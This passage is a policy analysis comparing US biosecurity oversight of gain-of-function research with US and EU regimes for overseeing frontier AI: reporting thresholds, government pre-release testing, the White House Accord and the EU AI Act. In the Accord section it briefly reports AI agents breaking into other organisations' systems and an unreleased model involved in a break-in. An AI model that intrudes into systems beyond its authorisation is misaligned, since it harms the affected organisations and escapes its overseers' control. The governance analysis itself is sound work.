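The case that best tests a list came just before it, in 2011. Two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 has killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spreads between people.

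NIH had funded both teams, and the public dispute began only after they had submitted their papers. In December 2011 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers came out that year. By then the teams had already made the viruses and dozens of people had read the methods, so the government was deciding only how many more people would learn them.

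Under the 2012 test, an official would have caught the experiments when reading the grant proposals. Highly pathogenic bird flu is on the test's list of agents, and greater transmissibility and a changed host range are on its list of effects. If a proposal had been vague about its aims, the agency could still have caught the experiments when it read the progress reports.

This is weaker evidence for lists than it looks, because the government issued the policy on 29 March 2012, in the middle of the dispute, when its drafters already knew which case the list had to cover. A better test is another federal list, which already included the virus and governs who may possess dangerous agents and how they must handle them. Those rules covered the security of the virus but not whether anyone should publish a way to make it spread.

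Catching the experiments would not necessarily have stopped them either. During the dispute, three NIH leaders, Anthony Fauci, Gary Nabel and Francis Collins, defended the work in a newspaper article, "A flu risk worth taking". Fauci argued that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, complains that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits, and that the government commissioned a large risk study only after the controversy. He is a virologist who campaigns against such research, and his essay is a polemic. But if he is right about the sequence, a list would have helped mainly because NIH would have had to write down its reasons and agree a publication plan before it spent the money.

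### From a list to a ban

A 2024 policy extended oversight to more research and brought dual-use research under the same rules as work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The latter had been under separate guidance since 2017. Researchers still made the first assessment, as NIH explained to applicants, but NIH had to approve any risk-mitigation plan. COGR, an association of research universities, warned its members to expect substantially more projects for their committees to examine.

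Universities had prepared for the new rules to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace the rules within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also moved to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous.

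NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later. For existing grants, the presidential ban relied on scientists to report their own work. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told grant holders to review their projects and identify any that might qualify. In June, NIH said it would end support for certain foreign projects and suspend the rest, and the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* reported that researchers had until the end of the month to say whether their grants complied.

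The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and drops the list of agents. The seven effects are almost unchanged, but they now apply to any biological agent or toxin if the research could have significant negative consequences for society.

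| | 2014 policy | 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | 15 agents and seven effects | Any agent or toxin, seven effects and a risk of serious harm to society |
| First judgement | Scientist, then the institution's committee | Scientist, who attests in writing, and the institution, which certifies the answer |
| Outside check | Funding agency | Funding agency and a single federal review body |
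| Deadline for notice | 30 days after the committee's review | 24 hours if funded work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Usual result of a flag | Work continues under a plan | Work stops until reviewed, and loses federal funding if the ban applies |

The 2026 policy bars agencies from funding research that is intended to produce one of the effects, produces it or has a substantial risk of producing it. Agencies may fund research that only has the potential to produce one, once the review body has examined it and the scientists have a plan to keep it out of the prohibited category. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but very unlikely. The ferret experiments were designed to make bird flu more transmissible, so they would probably fall under the funding ban today,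 whereas the 2012 policy would have required a plan for them.

Most of this is not yet in operation. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps on hold the projects the agency had already flagged until it sets its own requirements. They were still on hold in late November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers.

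### How much do scientists miss?

The evidence on this is poor. In May 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused researchers of failing to acknowledge the harm that gain-of-function work could do, and said earlier policies lacked adequate enforcement. These were claims by an administration justifying a change in the rules, not measurements. The ferret experiments show that scientists and their funder can go ahead with work that outsiders find alarming, but that is only one case.

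The older rules were also badly suited to producing better evidence. In 2012 the White House asked agencies how many projects of concern they had identified from proposals and how many from progress reports. Those figures could show how often a danger emerged after a project was funded, but not how many projects of concern everyone had missed. Counting those would require someone to re-examine the projects that scientists had marked as harmless.

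The 2026 policy lets the review body audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. In these attestations, scientists declare that their proposed work is not dangerous. If the body chooses which attestations to audit at random and publishes the error rate, governments will have a decent estimate of how well scientists classify their own work. But the policy doesn't require any audits, and the body's annual public report has to cover only its recommendations to funders.

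Audits also change the incentive to report. Suppose a scientist believes that an honest answer would cost her a $2 million project. If the review body audits a quarter of all negative answers and catches every false one it audits, the penalty must exceed $8 million for honesty to be in her financial interest (from the inequality c < pF). A ban on federal life-science funding can last at most five years, so a laboratory that receives $1 million a year would lose at most $5 million, which is too little. But agencies may treat her violation as her employer's, and a large university could lose far more than $8 million. The university therefore has a stronger financial reason to check her answer than she has to give an honest one.

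The audits will be less useful for catching unexpected results, because scientists make these declarations before they receive funding. If an experiment goes wrong in its second year, the agency depends on the 24-hour notice, or on colleagues or a progress report if the notice never comes. The government has tried to address this by penalising failure to recognise dangerous research as well as failure to report it. A scientist who avoids looking closely at an odd result can now be penalised, but an honest scientist who misses something might be too, and it may be hard to prove which of the two happened.

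### The case for trusting the laboratory

The scientists doing the research know it best. A committee in Washington would struggle to tell which of several hundred virus studies was likely to produce a more transmissible strain. This is a good argument for letting scientists make the first judgement, but a weaker one for letting them make the only one. In the ferret dispute, the experts understood the experiments but disagreed with their critics about how much risk the public should bear, a question on which virologists have no special authority.

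The objection to broad triggers is stronger, because many ordinary experiments alter a microbe's host range or drug resistance, often to develop a treatment. NTI, a security organisation that favours tighter safeguards, warned in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the 2025 order also threatened research that protects people from biological threats. Infectious-disease specialists said much the same about the 2026 policy in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The government replies that its policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products and countermeasures. Work that is critical to national security or to a declared emergency also qualifies for a faster review, normally within 30 days.

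The delays so far support the critics. NIH began suspending projects in June 2025, and 17 months later it still had no working procedure for releasing those found acceptable. A cautious scientist who flagged a harmless project under the 2014 policy lost some time to committee review, but under the pause she could lose the project for more than a year. That gives scientists a reason to read the definitions narrowly, which would defeat the purpose of asking them to flag projects.

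### What an AI laboratory could borrow

Several features would transfer easily to an AI laboratory. One is a review committee whose members have no stake in the project. Another is the continuing duty to reassess the work, since a model, like a virus, can do things the proposal didn't anticipate. The random audit of negative answers may be the most useful, because many AI rules also rely on self-classification.

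The list of agents would not work for AI. A biologist knows when she is working with Ebola because she has to obtain the virus and keep it in a secure freezer. An AI developer takes no equivalent step. The same general-purpose model can design detergents and toxins, and its developers find out what it can design only by testing it. The list of effects is a better guide, and the biological capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves resemble it.

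The 2026 policy does not cover purely computational research, including AI models that design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or entity of concern is involved. The enzyme team could therefore train its model and generate toxin designs without coming under the ban. The policy would apply once the team sought federal money to make a toxin that met the definition. The White House science office has promised to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in computational research.

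The other obstacle is that every penalty specific to the policy works by taking away federal research funding or excluding an institution from it. These penalties reach some privately funded work, since a university with federal life-science grants must report potentially dangerous projects once a year even if a company or foundation pays for them. An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures and warned that refusal may affect its chances of federal money later. That warning might worry a small biotechnology firm that hopes for a grant, but it would matter very little to an AI company that raises billions from investors. The government acknowledges in the policy that even for pathogens, stopping dangerous work at every American institution would take further legislation.

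## The United States government and the frontier laboratories, 2023 to 2026

The American pathogen rules depend on federal research money, which the largest AI companies can do without, so two presidents have tried other ways to find out what those companies are building. Joe Biden ordered them to report under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Donald Trump ended that requirement and has mostly relied on agreements that companies can decline, although in June 2026 his Commerce Department also used export-control law in a way that took two models off the market overnight. Congress has set no national rules for frontier AI, and Axios describes the current approach as an ad hoc mix of executive actions, voluntary schemes and interventions in single companies.

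### The duty to report, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber-attacks, or could evade human control. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents mostly use that law to make companies fill military orders first, but section 705 also lets them demand information from companies to study the country's industrial base.

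It is hard to tell in advance which models fit that description, so the order used computation as a stand-in until the Commerce Department came up with a better criterion.

| What the company had | When it had to report |
| --- | --- |
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | Capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

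The first and last thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, or a month at 40% of its theoretical speed. Commerce would therefore learn about most of the sites where someone could train a reportable model, as well as about the models themselves.

A developer above the threshold had to report its current and planned training, its protection against theft, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. The owner of a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Neither had to wait for a reply, so the requirements gave the government advance notice but no power to stop the work.

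The biological threshold is the most relevant one for the enzyme laboratory. A model trained mainly on biological data, such as proteins or genes, met it with a thousandth of the usual computation. A small model could still have fallen below it. But Biden's officials had recognized that a model might be dangerous in biology long before it was large, and no federal trigger made public since then takes this into account.

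In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would notify the bureau of any covered training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer its follow-up questions. The bureau never finished the rule. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

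Under the Defense Production Act, someone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on data centres, though the prison term might do more to deter an executive. The reporting duty ended too soon to show whether companies would have reported fully.

### Testing by agreement

One arrangement, government testing of new AI models, survived the change of president. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, access to their major new models before and after release. The AI Safety Institute did the testing, and the Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then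 the earlier agreements had been renegotiated to match the administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

These agreements give the government more than a notice would, because its own staff can use the model. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what a thief or a determined user might get out of it. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work takes place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

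This partly solves the problem of self-classification. If the enzyme team had such an agreement, a government chemist could ask the model for toxins and see the result without relying on the team leader's opinion of it. But the team would have to sign up first, and it could leave. The Congressional Research Service adds that the original agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

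### An early look at models that can hack

After Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in the spring of 2026, administration officials considered making review before release mandatory. A preview of the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, instead makes review voluntary and allows the government at most 30 days of access, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

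As the order appears in the Federal Register, a developer that accepts goes through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials test the model's cyber abilities against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
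4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The trigger is therefore a threshold of hacking capability alone. A model that was very good at designing toxins but could not break into a computer would not meet it. The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners rather than to the public, so the government may see the model some time before the public launch. The order does not say what happens if officials dislike what they find.

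The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody with the right expertise able to catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on the developers for funding. However, they are partly funded by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking.

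The order does not name CAISI, although Commerce had designated it as industry's main point of contact for testing. The order mentions only NIST's director, through whom Commerce is consulted.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August, a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline but would not say what they had agreed, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House briefed companies the next day. It had no plan to publish the text and would share the details only with participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The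 Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a covered model as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, with no clear definition of the last two terms. If this description is right, "national security risk" could include biology, which the order leaves out. The framework would also exclude open models, whose weights anyone can download, while the order has no such exception.

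The developer hands over the model itself. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, for up to 30 days, and that a mix of administration officials would run the review. They would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs.

Testing a finished model makes the results more relevant, because testers see what customers will get, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for months. An unreleased OpenAI model had been involved in a break-in at another company weeks earlier. One reported term, that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, might help. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's staff, but it could mean government staff, in which case the term would protect trade secrets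 and not restrict internal use. The full text would show which reading is right.

The secrecy also weakens the scheme in practice. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they do not know enough about what they would be volunteering for. Developers will also struggle to comply with a trigger they cannot read.

### Is this licensing by another name?

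The review is officially voluntary, and on paper that is correct. A company can decline to take part, or can release a model while officials are still testing it, without breaking any rule in the order. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the change from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying their releases, according to Insurance Journal (2026). That seems plausible if the review overlaps with a company's final preparations, but less so if officials want a finished model and the company has nothing left to prepare.

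Events in June make the official answer look incomplete. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), presumably because it could not sort its customers by nationality so quickly. The reported concern was that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

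The restriction had eased for at least some users by July, when Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5. The episode also shows how little Trump's promise against licensing covers. Under the order, nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, but a later section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore impose a licence requirement under export law without contradicting the order.

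The second intervention was gentler. On 25 June Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 while the government built its framework. OpenAI planned a limited rollout, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". No order compelled him to limit the release, but he knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before.

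The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form". Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* predicts that participation will be close to mandatory, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

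In the inequality c < pF, F is the penalty for staying out. The formal penalty is zero, but the informal one is whatever a company thinks an annoyed administration might do. Anthropic's experience has made that informal penalty look large. In February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with it. A source told Axios that firms take part to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

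The best evidence of de facto licensing would be a company that suffered for refusing a review. Anthropic comes closest, but its dispute with the Pentagon was about military uses and began before the framework existed. A White House request seems very hard for a handful of large American companies to refuse, which gives officials some power to delay or narrow a release. Small laboratories may never receive a request, and Chinese ones can ignore it.

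Calling this "licensing" still slightly overstates how formal it is. An applicant for a licence can usually read the criteria, get a decision with reasons and appeal. OpenAI received a request, with no obvious way to appeal against it.

### The White House Accord

By September 2026 several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now wants agencies to use for AI. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, has four "layers of controls and audits".

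1. **Controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack into or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
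3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses the same things.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed.

In the remaining clauses, the companies agree to meet to establish standards and best practices. They accept that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and they commit to the controls whether or not a law requires them.

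None of the four layers includes a report to the government. If the enzyme laboratory signed up, its biosecurity controls might well catch the toxin result, which the June order would not, and a report would go to a committee of the laboratory's own board. That committee can question the team leader, judge her work and have her removed, so it meets most of Bovens's definition of accountability. But it answers to the company's owners, and a government official would learn of the result only if someone chose to pass it on.

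The choice of auditor matters a good deal, but the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can presumably hire whom it likes. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", covers only the companies that signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, who both attended the White House meeting, among those who did not sign.

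Soon after the White House accord, on 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to follow it up, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Crowell & Moring says the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027.

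No dates were set for the companies until 3 December, when officials met the accord's signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of what they agreed.

| By | What the companies will do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting controls in place |
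| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, which the original page did not, but they help much less in catching one that does the work badly. The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so at first it may have little to audit against. The published summary also sets no date for giving the government an auditor's findings.

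### The office that does the testing

CAISI would be the natural body to read such findings. In October it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but it remains very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ARIA planned to spend roughly $10 million a year on a single laboratory.

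The centre's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also serves as the centre's acting director, and staff have left. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A company has some interest in competent testing, if only because slow testing delays its launches.

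Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could happen, and an informal arrangement makes it hard to tell who made which changes.

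The end of the centre's public reports is probably more serious. It had been reporting on how safely certain AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped. Like Bovens's ombudsman, the centre can't fine a company or block a model, so publishing an unflattering result was the only penalty it could impose by itself. The Associated Press compares it to the federal office that crash-tests cars and publishes the data, so that drivers can look up how a car did. The public has no equivalent data for the newest AI models unless the developer publishes it.

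A second tester can partly make up for a weak one, and Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded tester in the world. In September, however, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relays the original report by Politico, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

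An American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits the claim only if the Americans had tested it first. The institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic may therefore have withheld it because the White House wanted it to, or out of its own caution about a dangerous model.

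The policy did not last long. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute could again test the most powerful models before release. He had won back access by lobbying. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The companies had voluntarily agreed to let the British test their models, and a request from a third party was enough to interrupt the testing.

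### What an agency may require without a new law

A president cannot impose a duty on private companies by executive order unless a statute or the Constitution authorizes it. The Supreme Court held this in 1952, when it stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Whether an agency can rely on an order therefore depends largely on what it wants to require.

Reports are the easiest thing for the government to require. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows it to demand information for studies of the industrial base, and frontier AI is plausibly part of that base. The law is temporary and lapses unless Congress renews it. A company could also argue that Congress meant the law to cover supply shortages, not the results of safety tests. That argument would have some force against a permanent system of quarterly reports covering everything a laboratory does, but less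 against a few questions about models with military uses.

A rule that made companies wait for permission would be much harder to defend on the same basis. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance, a principle known as the major questions doctrine. Deciding which AI models Americans may use looks like such a question. Since 2024, courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so an agency that claimed a licensing power under an old law would have to persuade judges that the law grants it.

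#### The export-control letter

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic tested an old law. Export rules let the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly often, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because the letter applied to every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States on temporary visas.

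Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in it. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. It also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if doing so "releases" them. A customer who types a question into Fable sees the answer but not the model's weights or code. Commerce explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

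Commerce could reply that a chatbot's answers leak the technology, because a rival that asks enough questions can use the answers to train a copy, a method called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering software. With effort, someone can work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to something like its source code, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version as an export. If the risk of copying doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

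That seems the better argument, though no court has ruled on it in the Anthropic case. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from ordinary judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce has a stronger case for controlling the model weights themselves, because a company that sends weights abroad does hand over the technology. But the Trump administration made that case harder to argue in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created a specific export category for model weights.

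#### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power both to require reports and to impose bans. Courts usually let the government make companies disclose plain facts, such as how much computing power they used, but are more suspicious when it demands opinions on contested subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. An AI company could make the same argument against a duty to state how dangerous its model is, although a confidential report to an agency raises fewer difficulties than a public one.

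Stopping a release is more open to legal challenge. Courts have held that computer source code can be protected expression, but whether this extends to model weights remains unsettled. Legion Legaltech argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's economic powers under sanctions law. Commerce used a different law, so the exemption might not help the plaintiff, but it would make it risky for the Treasury to try the same thing under sanctions law.

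#### Private standards

An agency without its own expertise will want to borrow the companies'. Federal law has encouraged this since 1995, when Congress told agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical. But a private body may not have the final say over other people's businesses. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers fix wages and hours for the rest. In 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy fund in which a private company does the calculations, because the Federal Communications Commission keeps control of the result.

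The Accord raises no such problem today, since nobody has to obey it, but Congress could create one by acting carelessly on the codification clause. A law that required every developer to follow whatever standards the six signatories agreed on at their next meeting would resemble the coal law, with Google and OpenAI in the place of the big producers. An agency could lawfully study those standards, hold a public consultation and adopt a fixed version as its own rule. It could also hold each company to its own published promises, because then no company would be governing its rivals. Either job would require staff who can tell whether a standard is good or merely convenient for the companies, and CAISI's $10 million can pay for only a few of them.

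#### Classification

The government may keep its benchmark secret. Secrecy protects the test, because a published list of hacking tasks would soon turn up in training data, but a developer may then learn that its model is covered without learning why. Officials share assessments only "as appropriate", and a company's engineers may need security clearances to read them.

Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify a laboratory's discovery only if the government owns or controls the information or paid someone to produce it. Nuclear weapons data is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act covers it whoever discovers it. No similar statute covers toxins or AI. If the enzyme laboratory were privately funded and told CAISI about its result, the agency could classify its own notes on the conversation, but the team leader would generally remain free to publish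 her own notes.

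## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to notify the European Commission when a model they are training is likely to rank among the most powerful. They can train a model of any size without a licence. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to notify it. In the United States, a privately funded laboratory that found its model could design toxins would generally not have to report this to the government.

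### Notice without a licence

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the European market. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

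The provider then has to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The two weeks can start as soon as "it becomes known" that the model will meet the condition, according to *Article 52*, the European Commission's official text of the procedure. *Recital 112*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that notice can come this early because developers allocate the computing power in advance.

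The provider does not have to wait for an answer. It may argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A provider that disagrees with such a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

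This leaves providers less room to classify their own models than most of the American arrangements do. The provider counts its own operations, but a count is harder to distort than a judgement about "weapons potential". The Commission, unlike the director of the National Security Agency, can also classify a model that its provider never submitted, though it first has to learn that the model exists.

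### Working out the threshold

Developers usually estimate the computation in a training run with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only these "active" parameters.

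Take a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is well above the European threshold but only about a third of the 10^26 in California's law and in Biden's revoked order. The model would cross the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens. On a cluster running at 40% of its theoretical 10^20 operations per second, the entire run would take a little over ten days. Because the developer knows both numbers before training starts, the two-week notice period begins before the model crosses the threshold. If it began only at the crossing, the developer could finish training before the notice was due.

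The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to process long documents, which is often small, and all computation after the main training run, which may be substantial. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. They also use models to write training data for other models. The Act counts such computation if it is meant to make the model more capable before release.

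This can decide whether a model is covered. With 7 × 10^10 active parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. If later training adds another 60%, the total is just over the threshold and the provider has to notify.

Even a perfect count of operations would become a less reliable guide to what a model can do over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If they halved the requirement every year, in two years someone could match the 3.6 × 10^25 model with 0.9 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and almost any model does better on hard problems if it has more time to work on them after training. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more models that are no longer near the frontier will cross the threshold.

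The Act lets the Commission address this by changing the threshold or by designating a smaller model whose capabilities or reach justify it. Neither power would help much with the enzyme model, which is probably too specialised to count as general-purpose. The Act has no equivalent of the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models.

### The Code of Practice

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives few details of how to do this. Independent experts supplied them in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance, not a substitute for the law. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters cover general-purpose models, and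 its safety and security chapter covers those with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it would act, and sends it to the Commission's AI Office. It also writes a report on each model, explaining how it tested the model and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The tests must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyber-attacks and large-scale manipulation. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can question both documents, but the company does not need the office's approval to release the model.

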